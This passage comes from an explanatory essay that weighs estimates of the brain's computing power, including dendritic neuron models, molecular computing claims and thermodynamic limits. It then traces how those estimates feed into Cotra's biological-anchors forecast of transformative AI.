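The smaller number may be too low. Branch-ELM works only if it is given information about which synapses are neighbours, and its accuracy falls if the inputs are shuffled, but that seems a fair use of information because anyone modelling a brain would have the anatomy. The random inputs are a bigger worry. In a separate simulation of one branch with nine synapses, Beniaguev and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that the cell responds differently depending on whether the outermost synapses fire first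 or last. A single total for the branch discards that order. Orderly sequences almost never occur in random input, so a model that leaves them out could still get a high score. If the brain's wiring delivers such sequences often, Branch-ELM may be too simple. The extra computation need not be large, though, since a network with four hidden units captured the effect of order on that branch.

### The tree-structure argument

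Carlsmith gives a general reason to expect dendrites to add little compute. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses, and a model spends 1 FLOP on each input and 10 FLOP on each nonlinear function. A point neuron takes 1,000 FLOP to add up the inputs and 10 to decide whether to fire, or 1,010 in all. If the synapses are instead divided equally among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, each branch takes 110 FLOP, for a subtotal of 1,100. The cell body takes another 10 to add up the branch outputs and 10 for its own function, which brings the total to 1,120, only 11% more than the point neuron.

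The extra layer adds so little computation because dendrites form a tree, in which each input belongs to one branch and each branch leads to one place. In an ordinary deep network, every unit can send its output to every unit in the next layer, so adding a layer adds many connections. The argument holds as long as a neuron has far fewer separate processing units than synapses, which appears to be true. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* proposes measuring a neuron's complexity by how many NMDA spikes it can produce at once without the spikes affecting one another, and suggests that even a looser count would be about the number of branches.

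The toy example is too simple because it assumes that signals travel only towards the cell body. In real dendrites, voltage spreads in both directions and spikes travel back from the cell body into the branches, so one branch's response can depend on recent activity in the rest of the cell. An accurate model may therefore need connections that a tree does not have.

The example also counts each operation once, ignoring how often it is repeated. Suppose each synapse receives one spike a second, and the model adds an input only when a spike arrives but recalculates every nonlinear function each millisecond because NMDA currents are still changing. The point neuron then takes about 11,000 FLOP/s and the branching neuron about 121,000, which is eleven times as much instead of 11% more.

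The fitted models show a similar pattern. If a program processes every synapse at every step, the smallest Branch-ELM needs only about four times as much computation as the point neuron fitted to the same data, because it has 5,329 parameters and the point neuron has 1,280. But 2,925 of the Branch-ELM's parameters are synaptic weights, which a program could skip whenever no spike arrives. The other 2,400 or so handle the branches and the stored values, and they are in use every millisecond. If the program skips inactive synapses, the point neuron needs very little computation and the Branch-ELM needs more than a hundred times as much. Dendrites could therefore matter a good deal to someone who starts from a low synaptic estimate, although a factor of a hundred is far smaller than a factor of a million.

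### Whether a neuron can do what its imitator can

The estimates so far measure how much compute it takes to predict a neuron. Kokotajlo objected that many things are hard to predict but not good at computing. Predicting where a falling leaf will land could take more computation than a laptop can manage, but nobody would use a leaf as a computer. Another commenter on the same post gave the example of a transistor, which takes three equations with 22 parameters to describe accurately, even though all that matters for the chip is whether it is on or off.

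Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, raised two technical problems in the same discussion. First, the experimenters had not tried the reverse task of imitating an artificial network with simulated neurons. Two kinds of system can each take a lot of computation to imitate with the other simply because they work differently. Irving thought this alone could easily account for a factor of ten, and the ELM neuron later showed that the mismatch accounted for far more. Second, he saw no reason why the computation needed per neuron should stay the same when a network imitates many neurons together, since errors in predicting one cell might hardly matter to what a large group of cells does.

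St Jules replied that a biological neuron can compute a wider variety of functions of its inputs than an artificial one. Kokotajlo took this to mean that a neuron, unlike a leaf, can be put to new uses, because changing the strengths of its synapses changes what it computes. But Beniaguev and colleagues pointed out that learning in a real neuron would correspond to changing only the weights in the first layer of the imitating network, while the deeper layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. A neuron therefore cannot learn everything that a seven-layer network of the same size could, even if the network predicts its spikes perfectly.

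In their 2020 paper they proposed a direct test. Since the artificial network imitates the cell, researchers could use it to find synaptic strengths that would make the cell do something useful, such as classifying handwritten digits or sequences of sounds. If the cell then performed the task, its complexity would be useful for computation, besides making the cell harder to model.

The preprint *What can a neuron compute* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a simulated rat layer 5 cell. The researchers trained a deep network as a "digital twin" of the cell, used it to calculate how to adjust the strengths and positions of the synapses, and made those changes in the detailed simulation. The cell learned to classify images and sounds much more accurately than point neurons. It also solved 10-bit parity, which means telling whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. No single threshold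 unit can do this, because switching any one input reverses the answer. Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors or collapsed the dendrites.

That is good evidence against the leaf comparison, at least for the simulated cell, but weaker evidence for a high estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary program can compute 10-bit parity in about ten operations, so solving it shows that the cell is versatile but doesn't take much compute. The training method also chose each synapse's position on the dendrites using calculations that a brain may be unable to make. Experiments on living animals would have to show that neurons use this ability, and the preprint includes predictions for such experiments to test.

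### Human neurons

The Jerusalem group now argues that human neurons are more complex than those of other mammals. In a July 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ido Aizenbud, Idan Segev and colleagues compared simulated human and rat cortical neurons by how hard they were for a network of fixed depth and width to imitate. In the university's announcement, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (Steigman, 2026), Segev calls a single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device".

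The team's data page, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, gives the formula for their Functional Complexity Index:

FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

A cell scores 0 if the network imitates it with an AUC of 0.999, and 1 if the AUC is 0.9. The 12 rat cells scored between 0.19 and 0.25, and the 12 human cells between 0.31 and 0.43. An earlier preprint on the index, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the difference mainly to the larger surface area and different branching of human dendrites, and to denser NMDA receptors with a stronger nonlinear response.

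The human cells were clearly harder to imitate than the rat cells, but this difference can't be converted into FLOP/s. On average, the AUC fell short of 1 by about 0.006 for the human cells and 0.003 for the rat cells. The networks had only three layers, yet all scored above 0.99 on every cell. The simulated cells may have been easier targets than the one from 2020, since they are labeled as having passive dendrites, meaning dendrites without active ion channels. Even so, doubling a small error is no reason to multiply the brain estimate by thousands. A more useful comparison would be the smallest ELM neuron that fits each human cell.

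The claim also rests on the simulations having realistic NMDA receptors. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that human neurons produced NMDA spikes less readily than rodent neurons did, which they attributed to the greater width of human dendrites. The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, since a larger dendritic tree could still have more places for such spikes to occur. But they make it doubtful that bigger dendrites simply mean more computation.

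### Evidence from working brains

Recordings from living animals have started to show dendrites acting partly on their own. In work that Scientific American reported on in August 2026, dendrites sometimes preserved traces of past activity or became active before the cell body did. The neuroscientist Attila Losonczy suggests that dendrites may serve as local memory devices. This fits the ELM neuron, which needed several stored values to predict well. The recordings strengthen the case that a neuron is more than a point, but they don't show how much compute the extra processing would need.

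Measurements of groups of neurons seem to favour simpler models. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) discusses a recent analysis of recordings from mice, in which the activity of relatively few other neurons accounted for more than 90% of the uncertainty about whether a given neuron was firing. The analysis treated each of these other neurons' contributions separately and ignored combinations. In the worm *C. elegans*, the figure was 62%.

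Dehghani argues that such results cannot determine what happens inside dendrites. His example is an imaginary cell with six inputs on two branches. The cell fires with a probability of 6% at rest, 46% if all three inputs on one branch are active, and 86% if all six are. For an observer who sees every input, the inputs' separate contributions account for 55% of the information they carry about firing. For an observer who sees only a single combined value at the cell body, the figure is 98.9%. The cell looks simple to the second observer because the inputs have already been combined.

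Dehghani is right about the mechanism. But what dendrites do might not matter for a brain estimate if a simple rule connecting neurons were enough to reproduce the brain's abilities. The mouse analysis doesn't establish that such a rule is enough either, because it relates neurons that are active at the same moment, while a working model would have to calculate what each neuron does next from what the others did before. The activity that the analysis leaves unexplained might also be the part that matters for a difficult task.

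Dendrites may also exist to support learning. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (Petrovici, 2026) reviews models in which separate compartments let a neuron carry several pieces of information at once. A synapse could then calculate an error signal from local information, and the network could learn by gradient descent without a central system distributing corrections. If that is the main use of dendrites, Carlsmith's estimate already includes some of their compute, because it allows for a learning method that needs about as much compute as this one.

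Complicated neurons matter for AI if they give a network abilities that the same compute spent on simple neurons would not. When the journal version of the experiment appeared, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said it was an open question whether they do. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested this with networks of ELM neurons that learned to add spoken digits and to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. With a fixed number of parameters, neurons of intermediate complexity did best. When they quadrupled the number of parameters for the text task, the best network went from 512 neurons with 15 stored values each to 1,024 neurons with 25. They saw a similar pattern when they fixed the number of FLOP instead.

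The smallest accurate imitation of the rat cell also had 15 stored values, so real neurons may be about as complex as is efficient. In that case, dendrites would be worth having, and networks of very simple units would waste some of their compute. But the experiment also shows that the number of neurons and their complexity are partly interchangeable, so an AI developer can partly make up for simpler units by using more of them, and doesn't need a deep network in place of every neuron in the brain.

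## The view that molecules inside cells do the computing

Even a deep network that predicts a neuron's spikes models only the cell's electrical behaviour. Each neuron also contains roughly a billion protein molecules that react with one another, and some researchers think these reactions do a large part of the brain's computing. Estimates based on molecules range from about 1e17 to 1e28 operations per second.

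### Proteins as processors

Thagard (2002) argues in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* that every cell is literally a kind of computer. Molecules from outside bind to receptor proteins in the cell's membrane and set off reactions among the proteins inside, and the cell may release molecules of its own in response. Some proteins work as switches, which enzymes turn on or off by attaching a phosphate group (phosphorylation). One enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage, and many such reactions happen at once. In 1997 Marcelo Magnasco proved that chemical reactions can carry out the operations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

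Thagard estimates that the brain contains 1e17 proteins, supposes that one neuron might influence a million others through hormones, and arrives at 1e23 calculations per second. Carlsmith lists this estimate as 1e21, but Thagard's paper gives 1e23.

The calculation has several problems. A billion proteins in each of 100 billion neurons makes 1e20 proteins, not 1e17, which would raise the total to 1e26. The product also contains no rate, so to get calculations per second, one has to assume that each protein acts once a second on every neuron it could influence. And a hormone carries the same message to every cell it reaches, so a model could compute the hormone's level once instead of a million times.

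The evidence linking this chemistry to behaviour comes mostly from the effects of drugs and the role of emotion in decisions. Caffeine blocks the signalling chemical adenosine and makes people better at solving problems. Prozac treats depression by keeping serotonin available at synapses for longer. People whose brain damage cuts off areas important for emotion can keep their verbal and mathematical abilities but become very poor at making decisions. Thagard concedes that little direct evidence ties particular chemicals to problem solving, but argues that chemicals affect emotions, which affect reasoning.

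This is good evidence that a brain model with no chemistry would get some behaviour wrong, but weak evidence for a high estimate of the brain's computing power, because a program might reproduce the effect of caffeine by adjusting a few numbers that apply to many neurons at once. Thagard compares models of the mind to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes, and doesn't claim that such models must include molecules. Sandberg doubts the total because a graphics chip could transcribe speech fairly well by 2015, and he finds it hard to believe that this takes only 1e-11 of the brain's computing power.

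### Microtubules

Microtubules are hollow rods, made of paired tubulin proteins called dimers, that help cells keep their shape. The physicist Jack Tuszynski estimated their computing power in 2006 by counting the states a dimer could be in: four for the tails of its two proteins, at least four for an electron that hops between two places inside it, and at least two for the breakdown of an attached fuel molecule. If these vary independently, each dimer has at least 32 states.

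Sandberg and Bostrom list Tuszynski's estimate as 1e28 FLOP/s, with 8e19 bits of memory and switching times of about a nanosecond, while Carlsmith lists it as 1e21 FLOP/s. Any such total depends heavily on the assumed switching time. If 8e19 bits each change once a nanosecond, the brain makes 8e28 changes a second, compared with 8e22 if they change once a millisecond.

The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose go further, proposing that the brain processes information at the quantum level. Carlsmith leaves such proposals aside and considers only ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom include a quantum level in their list of possible simulations but give no FLOP/s figure for it. If the brain did rely on quantum computing, FLOP/s might be the wrong unit.

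The number of states a molecule can occupy is little evidence of computing, since the molecules in a brick also have a vast number of possible states. To support a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, researchers would have to show that the signals a neuron receives change the states of its tubulin, and that those states then change the signals it sends. Neurons need microtubules to survive and keep their shape, but that doesn't show that each tubulin dimer processes information.

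### Chemistry at synapses and memory inside cells

The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla gives a much lower figure of about a million chemical "computations per second" for each neuron. For 1e11 neurons, the total is 1e17 per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. One of these computations may not equal one FLOP, but even at 100 FLOP each, the total would be 1e19 FLOP per second, still 10,000 times lower than Thagard's figure.

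The chemistry Bhalla describes also has the clearest link to behaviour, because it includes the reactions that strengthen and weaken synapses when an animal learns. Carlsmith accepts that molecules at synapses might carry out learning rules that need more than the 100 FLOP he allows per synaptic event.

Most of this chemistry is slow. Bhalla describes several kinds of chemical computation at synapses as taking seconds, and biologists call gene activation rapid when a cell starts copying the gene within minutes. Thagard thinks the variety of timescales, from microseconds at electrical synapses to days for some neuropeptides, adds to the brain's abilities, while Carlsmith treats slowness as a reason to expect less computation. Carlsmith's view is more persuasive for an estimate in FLOP/s, because a program rarely has to update a quantity that takes seconds to change. His argument may fail for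 learning that depends on the order of spikes a few milliseconds apart, because slow reactions then have to respond to fast events.

Neurons might store memories internally as well as in the strengths of their synapses. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that he had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can hold. Thagard describes DNA as a kind of permanent memory for the cell, and cites computer models by Bhalla and Ravi Iyengar in which chemical pathways form self-sustaining feedback loops. Such a loop could preserve a trace of a signal after it ends.

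But stored information is measured in bits, and a computer does no arithmetic on it until it reads or changes it. So if cells contain a large memory, a machine matching the brain would mainly need more memory, perhaps with little change in the FLOP/s required. The need for more memory could itself be a serious obstacle. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, estimates that the brain's synapses alone hold 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest of 170 AI processors in a survey holds 0.288 terabytes. Memory inside cells would widen that gap.

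### What it would take to simulate the molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom worked out what it would take to simulate the whole brain at each level of detail, in real time.

| Level | What the simulation tracks | Number of items | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Firing of neurons and state of synapses | 1e15 | 1e3 | 1e18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within cells | 1e16 | 1e4 | 1e22 | 10,000 |
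| Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 1e18 | 1e4 | 1e25 | 1e6 |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 1e19 | 1e4 | 1e26 | 1e7 |
| Protein complexes | States of proteins that have joined together | 1e20 | 1e4 | 1e27 | 1e8 |
| Distribution of complexes | Where those proteins are in the cell | 1e21 | 1e6 | 1e30 | 1e9 |
| Single molecules | Position and motion of every molecule | 1e25 | 1e15 | 1e43 | 3e14 |

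For the metabolome and every finer level of detail, each total is the number of items multiplied by the steps per second and by 1,000 FLOP per step. (The spiking network uses 10 FLOP per step, which Carlsmith points out should give 1e19 instead of 1e18.) Tracking single molecules takes thirteen orders of magnitude more computation than tracking the distribution of protein complexes, and nine of those come from using shorter time steps. Step length also matters at the proteome level, where the total would drop from 1e26 to 1e22 if protein concentrations needed updating only once a second.

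These figures estimate the computing power needed to simulate the brain's molecules, and we can infer almost nothing from them about how much computing the brain does. A glass of water contains nearly as many molecules as Sandberg and Bostrom count in the brain, so simulating the water by the same method would take almost 1e43 FLOP/s.

Whether a brain model can leave out molecules depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A system has this property when its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on small-scale details. For example, researchers can predict how light builds up in a laser without following each atom, and can imitate a computer's logic without modelling its electric currents. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation, so an accurate prediction has to include the smallest scales. Brain emulation assumes that the brain has scale separation somewhere above the level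 of atoms. It might occur at the level of synapses, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry, or at the level where a model can replace individual molecules with concentrations.

Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This is evidence against an easy separation, because it shows that small disturbances sometimes grow large enough to affect behaviour. But a model doesn't have to reproduce every disturbance. Random noise would make even an identical copy of a brain diverge from the original, and Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it stays within the range of behaviour that such noise would produce.

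The workshop poll's consensus range ran from the spiking network to the metabolome, but some participants disagreed with it. Two thought a coarser model might be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might have to include protein complexes or their distribution, though later ones could mostly rely on spikes and electrophysiology. Early emulations might need the extra detail because nobody would yet know what was safe to leave out. The poll asked about emulating a brain, and some participants had in mind the properties of a particular individual's brain. An AI system that only has to do the brain's tasks could need less detail.

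### The energy limit

The brain's energy use provides a check on the molecular totals. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. To erase a bit is to reset a memory that could have held 0 or 1, so that nothing afterwards reveals which it held. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

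1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0e-21 joules per bit

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 20 / 3.0e-21 ≈ 7e21 bits a second. Sandberg published a limit of 1.6e22, using 1.3e-21 joules per bit. The formula gives that value if the base-10 logarithm of 2 is used instead of the natural logarithm, which is probably how the error arose. The error makes the limit slightly more than twice as high as it should be, a small difference among estimates that disagree by many orders of magnitude.

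If each calculation erased one bit, Thagard's and Tuszynski's estimates would both require more power than the brain uses. Thagard's 1e23 calculations a second would need at least 300 watts, and Tuszynski's 1e28 would need at least 30 million watts. Real chemical switches use more energy than this minimum. Each phosphorylation consumes a molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, which provides about 1e-19 joules by Sandberg's figure. If the brain spent all its energy flipping protein switches this way, it could flip about 2e20 a second. Flipping 1e23 a second would take 10,000 watts.

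However, Landauer's principle limits erasures, and converting this into a limit on FLOP/s requires two assumptions. The first is that a computer can reproduce each erasing step with at most one FLOP, which is reasonable if the steps are simple, since a single FLOP consists of many elementary logic operations. The second is that everything the brain does to perform its tasks consists of steps that erase information.

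That second assumption could be false. A reversible process, whose inputs can be worked out from its outputs, erases nothing, so it has no such minimum energy requirement. Sandberg notes that computers could avoid the limit by using reversible operations, but that correcting their errors would take energy unless they were extremely slow and cold. The brain is warm and noisy, so it is unlikely to do reversible computing on a large scale.

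Analogue processes are harder to rule out. A planet follows its orbit without erasing any bits, yet a computer needs a lot of arithmetic to predict the orbit precisely. Similarly, voltages and chemical concentrations might combine signals using little energy but take many FLOP to imitate. This would raise the computing power needed to match the brain only if the brain's tasks depended on the fine detail of those processes. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than the energy limit suggests, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

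The computing that neuroscientists know about is far below the thermodynamic limit. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations a second for each watt it uses. At that rate, each operation uses enough energy to erase 10 million to 100 million bits at the limit. Neurons also need energy to pump ions and move chemicals around, so this gap leaves less room for hidden computing than a defender of the molecular view could argue. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum. If that inefficiency applied to the whole brain, its 20 watts could support only about 7e13 to 7e16 bit operations a second, close to the estimates based on synaptic events.

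### Counting a microchip at the wrong level

Counting every protein as a processor could overestimate the brain's computing power for the same reasons that counting every transistor overestimates a chip's. The V100 processor has about 2e10 transistors, and its clock ticks about a billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2e19 operations a second, which is 200,000 times the roughly 1e14 FLOP/s the chip actually performs. The count is too high because a single FLOP takes many transistors working together, while other transistors store data or do nothing on a given tick.

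Better experiments wouldn't necessarily reveal the level at which the brain computes. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. Although they could observe and alter any part of it, they found interesting patterns but no explanation of how the chip processes information. Evidence from drugs can also mislead, because a drug may disrupt a computation by affecting something that only supports it. Similarly, lowering a chip's supply voltage can disrupt every program running on it, even though the power supply does none of the arithmetic.

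An investigator could also underestimate computing power by missing the work done inside each unit. The V100 gets most of its speed from 640 units called Tensor Cores, each of which does 128 operations per tick. An investigator who found these units and assumed that each did one operation per tick would estimate about 6e11 operations a second, more than a hundred times too low. Treating a neuron as a device that merely adds up its inputs could be the same mistake. To show that molecules are the right level, researchers would need evidence that a model using average concentrations fails at some task the brain performs, and that tracking individual molecules fixes the failure.

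## The view that a higher brain estimate means later AI

In Moravec's toy model, a higher brain estimate delayed AI because people had to wait longer for a computer fast enough to run it. Once forecasters took training into account, a higher estimate mattered more, because a larger model takes more compute to run and also needs more data to learn from. The most detailed forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her central brain estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s, in line with Carlsmith's.

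### From compute to a date

Cotra's model starts by estimating how much compute it would take to train a single transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Because nobody knows the amount, the estimate is a probability distribution, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. She then forecasts the largest training run that anyone could afford in each year up to 2100. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's affordable amount. Better algorithms lower the requirement over time, which has the same effect as getting more compute for the same money.

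Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarises the three trends behind the affordability forecast. Algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Because all three trends eventually level off or slow down, a large enough increase in the computation required would make transformative AI unaffordable for the whole century.

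The model gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. By August 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040, according to Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute. A later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. A forecaster can still use the model's structure with different inputs, so its errors about dates don't determine how much a brain estimate should matter.

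### The anchors and their weights

The distribution combines six biological anchors, each a guess at the training compute based on some biological quantity. Three of them, the neural-network anchors, are based on the computing power of one brain and are estimates of how much training a network of about that size would need. They differ in the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.

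| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute, FLOP | Weight | Orders of magnitude added if the brain estimate rises by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% | About 1 |
| Short-horizon network | Brain's computing power, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Genome | Brain's computing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% | 1 |
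| Medium-horizon network | Brain's computing power, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Long-horizon network | Brain's computing power, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% | 1.8 |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% | 0 to 1 |

The medians and weights are Cotra's. The last column follows from how she calculates each anchor. (Epoch AI's summary gives the short-horizon anchor 15% and the long-horizon one 20%.) The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more compute than any anchor implies, in which case the model predicts no transformative AI this century.

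The choice of horizon matters a great deal. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback almost immediately, and Cotra thinks such training could automate a lot of work, such as answering customer service calls. But a transformative model might have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job.

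If researchers have to directly train the ability to learn, a single sample might involve months of trying to master something. Cotra reasons that evolution selected for this ability over whole generations, so the horizon could be as long as a generation. But human trainers can reward good steps before the final result is known, and a model might handle long problems by chaining short pieces of reasoning. Cotra considers a medium horizon the most likely.

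Karnofsky writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon length is not useful in practice for estimating the compute that transformative AI needs, because it is hard to measure and because developers can save compute with methods such as teaching easy tasks before hard ones. The three horizon ranges together cover nine orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, covers four, which become about seven when converted into training compute. Settling the brain estimate would therefore remove a large part of the uncertainty about training compute, but the uncertainty about horizon length, which is even larger, would remain.

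### Why the brain estimate counts almost twice

For the neural-network anchors, the calculation is:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (horizon length in subjective seconds) × (number of samples)

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The number of samples depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns:

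number of samples = 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8

Cotra applies this to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She supposes that it needs 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, somewhere between a bee and a mouse, and that the horizon is one hour:

1e11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

(Her text has 1e11 instead of 3e9, but only 3e9 gives her result.) That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which she gives as a reason nobody had done it.

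Cotra bases her inputs for a transformative model on the brain. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and she expects a model working at human speed to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. She settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would then have about 3e14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

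Suppose the brain estimate rises tenfold. The model then uses ten times as much compute for every second of training. It also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as many samples. Training compute therefore rises by a factor of 63, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, which Cotra rounds to two. Horizon length doesn't affect this factor, so it is the same for all three neural-network anchors.

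At this rate, raising the brain estimate a millionfold, from Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s to 1e21, adds 10.8 orders of magnitude to the training compute required. The medium-horizon median rises from 3e34 to about 2e45 FLOP. Even the short-horizon median reaches 6e41, above the current median for repeating all of evolution.

The exponent of 0.8 was a judgement based on limited evidence. Theoretical results suggested that data should grow in proportion to parameters, an exponent of 1, while experiments gave values from 0.37 to 1.39. In 2022 DeepMind's experiments with a language model called Chinchilla supported an exponent of about 1, with roughly 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each parameter. With an exponent of 1, a brain estimate 10 times higher makes training compute 100 times higher, and one a million times higher makes it a trillion times higher.

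The Chinchilla result, though, is about how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more data, whereas Cotra fixes the model's size by reference to the brain and asks how much data it needs. A developer can often reach the same performance with a smaller model trained on more data. The more freedom developers have to do this, the less we can infer from the brain about how large the model must be.

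The near-doubling also depends on why the brain estimate went up. Cotra keeps the ratio of compute to parameters fixed, so a brain that does more computing always implies more parameters. That makes sense if researchers discover more synapses, but much less sense if they find that each neuron does more with the synapses it has. Learning doesn't change a neuron's fixed physics, as Beniaguev and colleagues pointed out, so this extra computation raises the running compute without adding anything for the brain to learn. The number of samples would then stay the same, and a millionfold revision would add 6 orders of magnitude to training compute instead of 10.8. Very high brain estimates usually come from counting computation in dendrites and molecules, so the smaller figure is often more appropriate.

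### The allowance for less efficient machines

The figure of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second is ten times Cotra's brain estimate. According to Karnofsky, the factor of ten allows for the possibility that artificial networks are less efficient than brains. Part of the evidence is a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Cotra chose the low end of that range partly because a transformative model wouldn't need every skill that evolution gave humans. Like a tenfold increase in the brain estimate, this allowance multiplies training compute by about 63.

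A higher brain estimate ought to make this allowance smaller. Cotra compares AI models with animals to check the framework. She assumes about one FLOP/s per synapse, which puts a mouse brain at 1e12 FLOP/s. On that assumption, the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was roughly consistent with what they could do.

If every synapse took a million times as much compute, the same models would have used far less compute than a bee's brain. Anyone who still judged them about as capable as a bee would have to conclude that artificial networks get much more out of each FLOP than brains do. The allowance would then become a discount, cancelling some or all of the increase in the brain estimate. A forecaster who raises the brain estimate but leaves the allowance at ten implicitly assumes that the comparison with animals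 is uninformative.

### The lifetime anchor

If training an AI took only as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, the calculation would be short. Cotra takes about 32 years, or 1e9 seconds, as the time a person needs to reach peak productivity:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft, had already used about 1e23 FLOP by 2019. Cotra multiplies her estimate by 1,000, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary, which raises the median from about 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP.

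Cotra's main reason is that AI systems learn from much more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a model would have to learn or its designers would have to supply. She also compares training to manufacturing. In Christiano's comparison, artificial objects took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts, a worse ratio than for running them.

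She then rules out anything below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and partly discounts values up to 1e27. Companies could already afford runs in much of that range, and she reasons that one of them would have built a transformative model, or at least made a lot of money, if so little compute were enough. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raises its median to 1e28. It is also one reason the anchor gets a weight of only 5%.

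A tenfold increase in the brain estimate multiplies the bare product by ten, because the number of seconds in a childhood stays the same. The final median rises by slightly less, because fewer of the values are low enough to rule out. A much higher brain estimate would also weaken the case against the lifetime anchor. At 1e21 FLOP/s, a lifetime's computation is 1e30 FLOP, or 1e33 with the factor of 1,000. No company could have afforded that in 2020, so the absence of transformative AI would no longer be evidence against the idea that machines can learn about as efficiently as children. Raising the estimate is therefore a reason to shift some weight towards the lifetime anchor, which would offset part of the delay.

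### The genome and evolution anchors

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that each specify a large brain. Cotra gives the model 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome, and a horizon of 1 to 32 years. This fixes the number of samples, so the brain estimate affects only the compute needed to run the model. She doubts that researchers could quickly design such a compact network, but finds the genome somewhat plausible as a guide to how much of a model's training must involve long horizons.

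The evolution anchor doesn't use the human brain estimate. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 1e4 FLOP/s. With 1e21 such animals alive at any time over 1e16 seconds, the total is 1e41 FLOP. She thinks there is about a 90% chance that this much compute or less would be enough, so the anchor serves as a rough upper limit.

Whether a new brain estimate moves that ceiling depends on what researchers have discovered. The worms' total rises tenfold if every synapse in every animal takes ten times as much compute as they thought, but it doesn't change if only the large neurons of mammals are more complicated. The combined total could still rise in the second case, because by Cotra's figures the animals with the largest brains now do about as much computing in total as those with the smallest.

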